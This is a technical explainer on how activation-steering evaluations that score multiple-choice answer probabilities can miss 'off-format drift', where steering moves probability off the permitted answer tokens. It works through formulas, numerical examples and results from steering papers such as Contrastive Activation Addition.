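# Off-format drift in log-probability evaluations of steered language models

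## How steering is scored from answer probabilities

Off-format drift occurs when an intervention on a language model lowers the total probability that the model gives to the answers a test permits. The term is not standard, and papers that discuss it refer to option mass, valid-answer probability or coverage. The problem comes up mostly in research on steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed vector, to change its behaviour without retraining. Researchers often test a steered model on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of a few permitted answers, such as A and B. This comparison gives a number even when the steered model would hardly ever reply with A or B.

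IBM's *Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA)*, a tutorial notebook for a steering toolkit, shows an example of this behaviour. It runs Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model Meta released in 2023, on twenty questions in which users describe themselves and ask the model to pick (A) or (B). Without steering, about fifteen of the twenty replies take a side, and most of those name a letter. The notebook then subtracts a sycophancy vector, a direction meant to capture agreement with the user, at a strength of −10. The first eight steered replies all open with "I'm just an AI assistant", and many then survey the arguments or say that the model cannot choose. IBM describes this as a reduced tendency to agree with the user, which is accurate but incomplete, because much of the change is that the replies no longer answer the question.

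IBM generated whole replies, so readers can see that the replies changed in kind. The notebook does not report answer probabilities. Comparing only the probabilities of A and B would have given a score for each of the twenty questions but no sign of this change.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. At each step the model computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

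p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every token gets some probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The log-probability of token t is the natural logarithm of p(t), which equals z_t minus the logarithm of the sum. The sum is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

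First-token scoring takes the answer from these probabilities at the start of the reply, without generating any text. This only makes sense if the reply should begin with the answer, and in ordinary chat it often doesn't. Many of the unsteered replies in IBM's notebook begin with "Based on" and give the answer letter some sentences later. Researchers therefore tend to start the reply themselves with an opening called an answer prefill, such as "My answer is (", so that the next token should be a letter.

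### Contrastive activation addition

Much of the multiple-choice protocol in steering research goes back to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method that IBM's notebook reproduces. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts from questions with two options, one of which shows the behaviour being studied. In one question, the model is told that its developers want to replace its core goal, and it chooses between accepting the change (option A) and objecting (option B).

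The team made two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the answer that matches the behaviour and one ending in the other letter. They ran both copies through the model and recorded the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of the network adds its output, at the position of the letter. The steering vector for layer L is the average difference:

v_L = (1/|D|) Σ [a_L(prompt, matching letter) − a_L(prompt, other letter)]

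where D is the set of questions and a_L is the recorded activation. The sets ranged from 290 questions for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) to 1,000 for sycophancy. The two copies of a question differ only in the last letter, so the subtraction is meant to remove whatever the question itself contributes and leave the behaviour.

The researchers multiplied the vector by a number, the steering strength, and added the result to the residual stream at one layer, at every position after the user's prompt. They rescaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 added a vector of the same size for every behaviour. To choose the layer, they tried layers across the network at strengths of −1 and +1, scoring 50 held-out questions per behaviour. They then tried other strengths at the best layer. Because they used the multiple-choice score both to choose the layer and to measure the effect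 of steering, a flaw in the score could also affect the choice of layer.

These three example rows are from the results for Llama 2 7B Chat, steered at layer 13. Each figure is an average over the 50 test questions.

| Behaviour | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

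Steering moves AI coordination (a readiness to side with other AI systems) and corrigibility in the intended direction, but sycophancy falls whichever direction the researchers steer. Although these results are three years old and concern a model that is weak by current standards, the scoring method is still used. IBM's steering strength of −10 is nominally ten times the table's, though the notebook may scale its vector differently.

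How to interpret the drop from 0.69 to 0.62 in the last row depends on how the figures were calculated. If they are plain probabilities of the sycophantic letter, the drop could come from probability moving from both letters to other tokens. If they are shares of the probability on A and B alone, the sycophantic letter must have become less likely relative to the other letter. Rimsky and colleagues describe them only as average token probabilities, which fits either reading.

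### Three scores

The probability of the answer that matches the behaviour is p(+), and the probability of the other answer is p(−). Steering papers use three scores calculated from these probabilities.

- The raw probability of the target answer is p(+) itself.
- The renormalised share is q = p(+) / (p(+) + p(−)), the target's part of the probability that the two answers hold between them.
- The answer log-ratio is m = log p(+) − log p(−), which equals the difference of the two logits.

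Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the target letter, 0.30 to the other letter and 0.10 to everything else. The raw probability is 0.60, the share about 0.67 and the log-ratio about 0.69.

Steering research uses the log-ratio in large part because of Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024). In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, they re-examined CAA on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so that the vector would not simply encode the difference between the letters A and B. They measured the mean log-ratio at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the results by least squares. The slope of that line is the dataset's steerability. A slope of 1 means that each extra unit of strength raises the mean log-ratio by 1, which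 for a single question would multiply the odds of the target answer by about 2.7.

Because the seven strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope reduces to a weighted sum, (1/7) Σ λ·m̄(λ), where λ is the strength and m̄(λ) is the mean log-ratio at that strength. The unsteered model (λ = 0) has no effect on the slope, and the strongest interventions have the most weight, with a reading at 1.5 counting three times as much as one at 0.5.

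The slope is also an average over questions that may behave quite differently. Tan and colleagues found several datasets in which steering moved the log-ratio the wrong way on almost half of the questions. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of steering as the change in the same log-ratio on each question, mostly at a strength of 1. Across 36 datasets, the log-ratio moved the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Findings like these have made the field more careful about averages, but they still depend on the assumption that the ratio between two answers describes what the model would do.

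Tan and colleagues also supply the best available evidence on what the CAA figures were. They write that Rimsky and colleagues used "the normalised probability of the positive answer", and add that this is a monotonic function of the logit difference. The second remark settles which normalisation they had in mind. A share taken over A and B alone can be written as

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

and so rises whenever m rises. A probability normalised over the whole vocabulary depends on every other logit as well, and could fall while m rose. The CAA tables are therefore best read as renormalised shares, on the word of a second team that followed the protocol closely rather than of the original paper. On that reading the odd sycophancy row reflects a shift between the two letters, and nothing in the table depends on how much probability A and B held together.

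The equivalence holds for each question but can fail for averages across questions. Two questions with log-ratios of 6 and −1 have a mean log-ratio of 2.5 and a mean share of about 0.63. Two questions with log-ratios of 1 and 1 have a lower mean log-ratio but a higher mean share, about 0.73. Ranking behaviours by steerability may therefore give a different order from ranking them by CAA's figures, even with identical models and questions.

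### Why the scores are popular

First-token scoring is attractive because it needs only one pass through the model per question and strength, with no text to generate. Most of Tan and colleagues' datasets had about 500 test questions, so seven strengths and 40 datasets require about 140,000 readings for each model. Generating and grading that many replies would take much more work.

Scoring from answer probabilities also doesn't require anyone to judge what a reply means. Rimsky and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each reply in their open-ended tests from 0 to 10, and they listed as a limitation that such ratings can shift with the wording of the scoring prompt. Tan and colleagues accept that open-ended text is what ultimately matters, but consider it hard to measure objectively. They rely on earlier reports that multiple-choice and open-ended results generally agree, but later measurements cast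 doubt on that claim.

The log-ratio is also better suited than the share to fitting a line. A model computes its logits from its last activation by a linear map, whereas the share flattens out near 0 and 1. For example, moving the log-ratio from 4.6 to 7 raises the share by less than 0.01. Tan and colleagues expect the log-ratio to be "more linear" in the activations that steering changes. This expectation is reasonable, and it is why a slope is a sensible summary.

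They also defend looking at only two tokens out of tens of thousands. They report that, with multiple-choice prompts, the two highest logits consistently belonged to A and B. This is the right sort of check, but they don't say whether the result held with the steering vector on. It also checks only rank, and two tokens can rank first and second while together holding well under half of the probability. Their other argument is that once a reply begins with A or B, the rest of it usually agrees with that letter. That seems right, but it applies only to replies that begin with a letter, and steering may have changed how often they do.

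Later work uses similar scores. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares methods on CAA's setup by accuracy and the average probability of the correct answer. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) normalises probabilities over the option labels and treats steering as an update to the log-odds between answers.

### Option mass

The ratio omits option mass, written M, which is the total next-token probability on the permitted answers. With two answers, M is p(+) + p(−). The term appears in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which is not about steering. The study renormalised the probabilities of four response options to sum to one, and kept their original sum as a measure of how completely the model had complied with the format.

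They also had to decide which tokens count as an answer. Because many vocabularies contain the same letter or digit twice, with and without a leading space, they added the probabilities of the two variants. This choice can change the result. For example, an option whose two variants each have probability 0.25 beats an option with a single variant at 0.40, even though a model that always emits its most probable token would produce the second option. Leaving out a common variant makes the option mass too low for reasons unrelated to steering.

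The raw probability of the target answer is M × q, while the renormalised share and the log-ratio don't depend on M because it cancels in the division. Suppose steering lowers the invented model's probabilities for its two letters from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.04 and 0.01. The share rises from 0.67 to 0.80 and the log-ratio doubles from 0.69 to 1.39, so steering appears to have worked on either score. But the raw probability of the target answer has fallen from 0.60 to 0.04, and the option mass from 0.90 to 0.05.

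## How answers can lose probability while their ratio moves

An answer's probability is its renormalised share times the option mass, so it can change in two ways. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(A) = log M + log q(A)

Steering may change either term or both, but the answer log-ratio depends only on q. The other tokens' logits affect the probabilities of the two answers only through the softmax sum, which cancels in the ratio. If a model gives A and B a combined probability of 0.98, raising the logit of every other token by 10 leaves the log-ratio unchanged but cuts the option mass to about 0.002.

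Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) published this split for steered models in *Why Steering Works*. They call the share "preference" and the option mass "utility", and put both on a log-odds scale, so utility becomes log[M / (1 − M)]. They derive the split by assuming that preference and utility are independent, but the algebra doesn't need that assumption, since M × q equals P(A) by definition. The assumption does matter for how to interpret M. They use "utility" to mean the ability to produce coherent text that does the task. Option mass is a reasonable measure of that ability when two letters are the only valid replies. It is less suitable in their open-ended tests, where the two "answers" are whole passages and even a perfectly competent model would give almost all its probability to other passages.

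The same cancellation can be seen geometrically. A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of its final activation with a fixed vector, the token's unembedding. When steering changes the final activation by Δu, the log-ratio changes by (w_A − w_B)·Δu, where w_A and w_B are the unembeddings of the two answer letters. Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but the log-ratio depends only on movement along one direction, w_A − w_B. Movement at right angles to that direction can shift probability onto or off the two letters without changing the log-ratio.

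### How fast the option mass changes

Suppose each extra unit of steering strength λ adds a fixed amount r_t to the logit of token t. Call r_t the token's rate. The log-ratio then changes by r_A − r_B per unit of strength, whatever the other tokens do. The option mass depends on all the rates. Its odds are

M / (1 − M) = Σ_answers exp(z_t) / Σ_others exp(z_t)

The derivative of the log of a sum of exponentials is a weighted average of the rates, so

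d/dλ log[M / (1 − M)] = r̄_answers − r̄_others

Here r̄_answers is the average rate of the permitted answers, weighted by q, and r̄_others is the average rate of all other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The option mass falls whenever the other tokens' logits rise faster on average than the answers' logits, even if both answers' logits are rising. The equation also holds at each steering strength when the rates vary with strength.

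In this invented example, "other" is a single token. The model starts with probabilities of 0.60 on A, 0.38 on B and 0.02 on "other". Each unit of steering strength adds 1 to A's logit and 3 to the logit of "other", and leaves B's unchanged.

| Strength | Log-ratio | q(A) | P(A) | M | Log-odds of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
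| 2 | 2.46 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.37 | −0.52 |
| 3 | 3.46 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −2.57 |

The log-ratio rises steadily, but the probability of A peaks at 0.69 at a strength of 0.75 and then falls. Other overtakes A as the most probable token at a strength of 1.70, and the two letters' combined probability drops below one half at about 1.75.

The log-odds of M fall almost in a straight line, by between 2.0 and 2.4 per unit. M itself does not, because

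dM/dλ = M(1 − M)(r̄_answers − r̄_others)

The factor M(1 − M) is about 0.02 when M is 0.98 and 0.25 when M is 0.5, so the same difference in rates lowers M about thirteen times as fast at 0.5 as at 0.98. In the table, the first unit of strength lowers the option mass by 0.15 and the second lowers it by 0.46. A pilot run at low strength can therefore look safe just before the drop. A small difference in starting mass can also greatly change the strength at which the drop occurs. If other began at 0.0001 instead of 0.02, M would start at 0.9999 instead of 0.98, and it would fall below one half at a strength of about 4.4 instead of 1.75.

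A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of other tokens with different rates. As strength increases, the fastest-rising ones make up more of the non-answer probability and raise r̄_others, at a speed equal to the variance of the rates among non-answer tokens. Drift can therefore accelerate, and the option mass may rise a little before it falls. A token that starts at a probability of one in a million, with a rate 5 above A's, becomes as probable as A at a strength of about 2.7, even though A starts at 0.60.

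Tokens do seem to gain or lose log-probability at very unequal rates. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) compared the average log-probability of each token in ordinary web text with and without a wedding-related vector. Most changes followed a roughly normal distribution, but both tails were heavy, especially the positive one. The tokens that gained most were mainly about weddings. A heavy positive tail is the condition under which a few initially negligible tokens can displace two answer letters, although this comparison did not use a multiple-choice test.

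### What drift does to each score

Drift does not affect the log-ratio as a measure of which answer the model favours when it does answer, but it inflates the log-ratio as a measure of whether steering makes the model give the target answer more often. In the example, the log-ratio rises by one point between strengths 2 and 3 while P(A) falls from 0.34 to 0.07. Drift can also hide an effect. If the example is changed so that neither letter's logit moves and other still rises by 3, the log-ratio stays at 0.46 at every strength, although at a strength of 2 the letters have only 0.11 of the probability. A vector that made a model decline to answer could produce this pattern, and the log-ratio would show no effect.

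The log-ratio can still be adequate for other purposes. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which looks for the parts of a network that carry the effect of refusal vectors, warns that the logit difference may miss some effects of steering. It repeats the analysis with a measure based on KL divergence, which compares probability distributions, and gets similar results. That is good support for using the logit difference to locate an effect, but it doesn't establish how much probability stays on the two tokens.

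The renormalised share has the same strengths and weaknesses, and it is also easy to mistake for the probability that the model answers A. At a strength of 3 the share is 0.97, but only 7% of replies would begin with A. The share overstates that frequency by a factor of 1/M, here about fourteen. It also flattens near 1, rising by only 0.05 between strengths 2 and 3, so the effect of steering seems to level off while the option mass falls by four fifths.

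More elaborate scores have the same problem if they start from renormalised probabilities. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another distance between distributions, between normalised option probabilities before and after steering. Taking the steering direction from the end of the scenario text, rather than from the position just before the answer, reduced this divergence by 91.5%. The divergence reflects only shifts among the options, so it does not include any probability that either direction moved off them.

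The raw probability of the target answer is exactly the chance that the reply begins with that token, so drift doesn't distort it as a measure of what the model will output. But it can mislead in either direction as a measure of preference between the answers. When researchers steer towards A, drift hides the shift in preference. In the example, P(A) falls from 0.60 to 0.34 between strengths 0 and 2, while A's share rises from 0.61 to 0.92. When researchers steer away from a behaviour, drift inflates the apparent success. In the version of the example where neither letter's logit moves, P(A) drops from 0.60 to 0.07 by a strength of 2, with no change in preference. This could happen with interventions like IBM's sycophancy vector, applied at −10.

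*Beyond Patching* (2026) addresses a similar problem in circuit discovery, the search for the components of a network that produce a behaviour. When other tokens take much of the probability, it also reports the difference P(A) − P(B), calculated from the full softmax. This equals M × (q(A) − q(B)), and in the example it rises from 0.22 to 0.52, then falls to 0.31 and 0.07. The fall is a useful warning, but a difference near zero could mean either that the answers are tied or that neither is likely.

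Another score counts answer flips, which are questions where steering changes the more probable of the permitted answers. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) counts an intervention as successful only if it changes the preferred answer from KEEP to STOP. A flip depends only on the sign of the log-ratio, so drift doesn't alter the count as a measure of relative preference. But drift makes the count overstate how many replies would change, most of all on the questions that are hardest to flip. Suppose the model starts with 0.90 on B and 0.08 on A, with the same rates as in the table. The answer flips to A at a strength of about 2.4, when the two letters together hold 6% of the probability. A researcher who counted flips in the unrestricted top token would record a change from B to a token that is not a permitted answer.

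Steerability, the slope of the log-ratio against strength, equals r_A − r_B when the rates are constant. In the example it is exactly 1 over any range of strengths, and every point lies on the line, so a good linear fit is no evidence that the model is still answering. With the seven strengths that Tan and colleagues used, the option mass would be 0.9996 at −1.5 and 0.63 at 1.5, yet the fit gives both points equal weight. Under drift, the slope still correctly measures how steering shifts relative preference, but it overstates how much more often the model will give the answer. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), for example, still uses the score. At very large strengths real models stop following a straight line, and including those strengths in the fit can make a vector that works well at moderate strength look weak.

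### Choosing a vector by its log-ratio

Researchers also use these scores to choose the layer and strength at which to steer, as Rimsky and colleagues did with the layer. Because the log-ratio does not include the option mass M, a search that maximizes it does not favor settings that keep the model in format. Two layers with equal log-ratios would tie even if M were 0.95 at one and 0.05 at the other. When the search is over strength, it tends to favor drift, because it picks the strongest setting available as long as the log-ratio keeps rising, and drift is usually greatest there. In the worked example, choosing the strength with the highest log-ratio gives 3, where M is 0.07, while choosing the one with the highest raw probability of A gives 1, where M is 0.83.

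Following the gradient has the same flaw. Ignoring the normalisation just before the logits, the direction at the final activation that raises the log-ratio fastest is w_A − w_B. Moving along it changes token t's logit at a rate of w_t·(w_A − w_B), so any other token whose unembedding has a larger component in that direction than A's will rise faster than A. Adding a component orthogonal to w_A − w_B would leave the log-ratio unchanged but could raise or lower the option mass, and the gradient contains no information about which.

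The best-studied case comes from fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a dispreferred response. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this using a single prompt with one-token responses. The preferred token often lost probability as the gap widened, in one setting falling from 0.99 to 0.03. Their analysis traces the loss to the geometry of the token unembeddings. Tokens gain probability when their unembeddings align with the difference between the two responses' unembeddings, and this difference can have a large component unrelated to the preferred token. When they trained a small model to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" gained probability. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the gains went largely to variants such as "yes" with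 a leading space, which an evaluation that adds up variants would still count as answers.

How much probability a token gains depends on its starting probability as well as its direction. With constant rates, each token's probability changes in proportion to its current value, so a likely token gains more than an unlikely one with the same rate. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a related result for DPO, that probability can move to outputs that are neither preferred nor dispreferred, particularly those that were likely before training. For steering, this suggests that the usual unsteered opening of a chat reply, such as IBM's "Based on", is more likely than a random word to gain the probability that the answers lose.

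A training objective can penalise low probability on the answers as well as reward a wider gap between them. Xu and colleagues train steering vectors this way with a method they call SPLIT, which penalises low probability on either answer. On Gemma 2 9B, SPLIT vectors scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined rating of concept, instruction-following and fluency, against 1.56 for the next best method. The gain is modest, a language model graded only 80 test items, and the score rates generated text rather than option mass. The study of shutdown responses instead orients its vector by the logit difference, then checks the summed probability of A and B to make sure that an apparent change of preference does not come from both answers losing probability.

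### Dropping questions that leave the format

Steering affects which questions the model still answers. If evaluators try to remedy the drift by discarding the unanswered questions and averaging the rest, the averages before and after steering cover different sets of questions.

Discarding off-format questions also biases the sample. When steering favours A, the permitted answers' average rate is lower on questions where the model still leans towards B, because that average is weighted by q. Other things being equal, the model leaves the format first on those questions, so discarding them removes the cases where steering has worked least.

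Four questions each start with a probability of 0.02 on other and have the same rates as before. Their probabilities on A start at 0.08, 0.38, 0.60 and 0.90, and B has the rest. The mean share of A is 0.50. At a strength of 1.5, it rises by 0.22 to 0.72. The question that began at 0.08 now has an option mass of 0.41, so a researcher who requires at least 0.5 drops it and gets a mean of 0.87, a rise of 0.37. Most of the difference between the two rises comes from removing a question with a low share of A, not from steering's effect on the other three.

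Keeping only the questions that stay in format at every strength, including zero, reduces this problem. In the example, both averages then come from the same three questions, and the mean rises by 0.23, from 0.64 before steering to 0.87 after. Each question is compared with itself, so the mean can change only if the results on those questions change.

If researchers keep only the questions that stay in format at every steering strength, their result applies only to those questions, and steering may affect the others differently. Adding one extreme strength to the experiment can also remove questions from the comparisons at all other strengths. To compare several vectors fairly, researchers need questions that stay in format under all of them, and there may be few. They can report how many questions went off format at each strength, or keep every question and calculate worst-case intervals.

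### A theory of steering strength

So far the rates have been arbitrary. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives them in a simplified model. The paper divides the vocabulary into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept, and assumes that every context contains tokens from a single concept. A token has one probability after any context that shares its concept and a lower one after any other context. The model stores a freely adjustable vector for each context, computes logits from it by a linear map, and has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is the mean vector of contexts with the target concept minus the mean vector of contexts without it.

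Under these assumptions, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ·r_t) and then renormalises. The rate r_t is the token's average log-probability over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative ones. It is above zero for tokens in the target concept and zero or below for all others. In this theory, the equation for option mass above holds for any set of tokens, such as A and B.

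According to the main theorem, as strength increases, a token gains probability while its rate exceeds the average rate under the current distribution, and loses probability once the average exceeds its rate. Since increasing the strength keeps raising that average, most tokens rise to a single peak and then fall, as A does in the worked example. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. The only exceptions to this rise and fall are the tokens with the highest rate, which always rise, and those with the lowest rate, which always fall. In the limit of large positive strength, the highest-rate tokens hold all the probability and share it in proportion to their original probabilities. The same happens with the lowest-rate tokens in the limit of large negative strength.

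On a multiple-choice test, the option mass therefore goes to zero in both steering directions, unless one of the permitted answers has the highest or lowest rate. The theorem on concepts gives the same limit for any concept that has no highest-rate or lowest-rate tokens. The text after the theorem describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered probability, but under the formula its probability goes to zero.

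Xu and colleagues find that utility usually peaks near zero strength and declines on either side, and they attribute the decline to steering that pushes activations away from the region the model learned to handle. Their curves fit closely, with R² mostly above 0.95, but the utility curve has up to eight adjustable parameters. Fixed, unequal rates would also produce a peak near zero in a large vocabulary, so the shape alone can't establish whether the decline comes from damaged activations or ordinary competition between tokens.

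Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculate how much steering raises cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts text on average. Near zero strength, the increase grows with the square of λ. The option mass M on a particular question changes linearly with λ, so M can fall noticeably on a multiple-choice prompt even when cross-entropy on ordinary text barely rises.

They tested the theory on eleven models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters. The rise and fall appeared consistently, although they chose the plotted tokens from the most probable ones at a strength of 200, which favours tokens that rise at some point. With vectors applied at middle and late layers, the tokens that took over were mostly related to the concept. For sycophancy they included "brilliant", "superior" and "absolutely". None of the listed words is an answer letter. The prompts were not multiple-choice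 questions, but it is hard to see why A or B would take over, since neither is part of the concept.

Real transformers depart from the theory in several ways:

- At intermediate layers, where most researchers steer, the tokens that come to dominate generally don't have the most extreme rates. At the final layer they do. Rates calculated at a middle layer are therefore a poor guide to where the probability will go.
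- Steering early layers gives more erratic results, and the dominant tokens are less often related to the concept.
- For some concepts and layers the most probable token over a range of strengths is punctuation, such as a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerates.
- Transformers rescale the final activation to a standard size before computing logits, so the logits can't grow without limit.

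Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, because of the rescaling, the steering vector dominates the activation as strength increases. The logits approach those of the normalised vector alone, so in the limit they do not depend on the prompt. The probabilities approach a fixed distribution instead of collapsing onto the fastest-rising tokens, and both the option mass and the log-ratio approach constants that are the same for every question. The unlimited rise of the log-ratio in the worked example is therefore realistic only up to some strength.

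### The linear log-odds law

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a simple law for how steering combines with examples in the prompt. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, which both interventions change:

log[p(c) / p(c′)] = aλ + b + γN^(1−α)

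Here c is the concept, c′ is its complement, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and a, b, γ and α are fitted constants. Steering adds the same amount to the log-odds for every prompt. The derivation assumes that the model represents concepts as nearly perpendicular directions and that a linear classifier can recover the model's belief.

The linear part follows from constant rates, with a equal to r_A − r_B, and requires no assumptions about belief. The law adds the assumption that the slope is the same across prompts, and it can be used to predict when behaviour will switch from one answer to the other. Bigelow and colleagues tested it with statements to which the model replies Yes or No, averaging over 100 random sequences of examples at each setting. On Llama 3.1 8B, predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on average.

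The law has only two outcomes, c and c′, whose probabilities sum to one. Bigelow and colleagues equate belief in c with the probability of the matching answer, so the law has no term for a reply that is neither Yes nor No. This does not matter if the law describes the renormalised share, but the law fails for raw probability once drift begins. In the worked example, the log-odds of P(A) against everything else rise from 0.41 to 0.74 at a strength of 1, then fall to −2.60 at a strength of 3, while the log-ratio remains linear. A close fit to the law is therefore possible at any option mass.

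The law also holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. The effect of steering was approximately linear between −1 and 1. Probabilities followed the predicted sigmoid curve between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two nihilism datasets. Outside those ranges, the probability of the matching answer converged to 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues describe this as behaviour breaking down towards chance.

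The rescaling result suggests a more specific explanation for the flat line at 0.5. If strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt, the model gives the same share to Yes on every question. Yes is the matching answer for half of the statements and No for the other half, so the average matching share must be 0.5, even if the model always favours Yes. Averages of raw probabilities would instead converge to M/2, which is close to 0.5 only if Yes and No still hold nearly all the probability. Bigelow and colleagues describe their measure as the token probabilities of Yes and No, which could mean either version. The renormalised share seems more likely, given how strong the steering is, and in that case the flat line doesn't show whether the model is still answering.

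Even within the linear range, a constant shift describes averages better than single questions. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their model fits averaged behaviour best, and Braun and colleagues found wrong-way effects on individual questions. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* reports a more systematic exception. On two question sets with Gemma 3 4B, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer started with more probability, even when that answer was wrong. A shift that is the same for every prompt can't produce this reversal. The evidence comes from one small model, but if the result holds more widely, the rates depend on the question, and a researcher can't infer the drift on one question from the drift on another.

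## Other effects that look like off-format drift

Steering can distort an answer score without causing off-format drift, for example if the vector favours the letter C regardless of which answer it labels. Option mass, M, can also fall while the model is still answering, for example if it replies "Absolutely" and the scorer counts only "Yes" and "No". Several of these effects can occur at once, and they need different tests.

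| Effect of steering | Option mass M | Renormalised share q | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops giving permitted answers | Falls | May rise, fall or stay the same | Add up the permitted answers' probabilities |
| Push towards a letter | Can stay high | Shifts towards that letter, whatever it means | Keep the vector fixed and reassign the letters |
| Push towards "yes" | Can stay high | Shifts towards "yes" on every question | Ask similarly framed questions whose answer is clearly no |
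| Answers in uncounted words | Falls | Can shift either way | See which other tokens gained probability |
| Incoherent output | Usually falls | Depends less on the question | Read whole replies, including replies to unrelated prompts |

### A push towards a letter

A vector built from multiple-choice questions can pick up the answer letters as well as the behaviour. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues measured how much, using NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. Cooking food on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. They built each CAA vector between two of the labels, using activations from just before the answer, and always listed taboo as A, normal as B and expected as C.

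They then added the unchanged vectors to prompts in which the letters stood for different labels. Suppose a vector points from taboo to expected, and C originally meant expected, but now A means expected and C means normal. The vector should make A more likely if it carries the meaning, and C more likely if it carries the letter. The researchers calculated the change in log-ratio for both the letters that now stand for the two labels (the semantic effect) and the letters that originally stood for them (the letter effect). They call it extraction-index following when a vector tracks the original letters.

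| A, B and C stand for | Letter effect | Semantic effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

These figures are averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2), minus the effect of random vectors of the same length. With the original letters the two effects are identical, so a standard evaluation would show a gain of 4.63 but could not distinguish between them. In the last two rows, the vectors on average push the model away from the label they were meant to favour.

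The vectors do seem to carry some meaning. If a vector only raised the target's old letter and lowered the other label's old letter by the same amount, the average semantic effect over the three pairs of labels would be zero when two labels swap letters and about −1.5 when all three change. The measured values are all above these predictions, though one is above by only 0.02.

To separate the effect of the letter from that of its place in the list, Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the rows and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. In all four models, the vectors' effect followed the original letter, or its counterpart in the new set, more than the original row. But the effect was much weaker with the new symbols. In Mistral it fell from 4.7 with A/B/C to 1.0 with X/Y/Z and 0.3 with digits, so a large part of the effect was specific to the letters A, B and C.

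They also found which part of the vector was responsible for the letter effect. For each model, they calculated the directions that most strongly change the logit differences between the letters and selected between 4 and 16 of them. The part of the vector along these directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest of the vector kept 1.0%.

That remainder could still have caused drift by moving probability off all three letters. The results can't show whether it did, because the paper measured the two parts of the vector using probabilities normalised over the three options and does not report option mass in the main text or appendices. The researchers already had the three letter probabilities, and adding them up before normalising would have answered the question.

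The letter effect isn't always stronger than the effect of meaning. In the test that varied rows and symbols, Qwen followed meaning more than letters, by 2.20 to 1.55. It did so again on MNLI, where the labels describe whether one sentence follows from another, but the other three models followed letters under all five reassignments. On Social Chemistry 101, a set of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the four models on average followed meaning more than letters every time.

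The last reversal may be due more to the steering layer than to the task. The researchers steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma about halfway through the network for Social Chemistry and about three quarters of the way through for the other two datasets. On NormBank, vectors applied at half depth also slightly favoured meaning.

One partial remedy is to build a vector under each of the six letter assignments and average them. On NormBank, this changed the overall balance from 0.58 in favour of letters to 0.96 in favour of meaning, although the balance for Mistral still slightly favoured letters. Averaging does not help keep M high.

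### Position, label and "yes" biases

Many models prefer a certain letter or position even without steering. That preference affects q but largely cancels when researchers compare the log-ratio before and after steering. Tan and colleagues found a bias that does not cancel. Some vectors work better when the target answer is A and others when it is B, even though they had balanced the letters when building the vectors. The preferred letter varied by dataset. For yes-or-no questions, steering generally worked better towards Yes.

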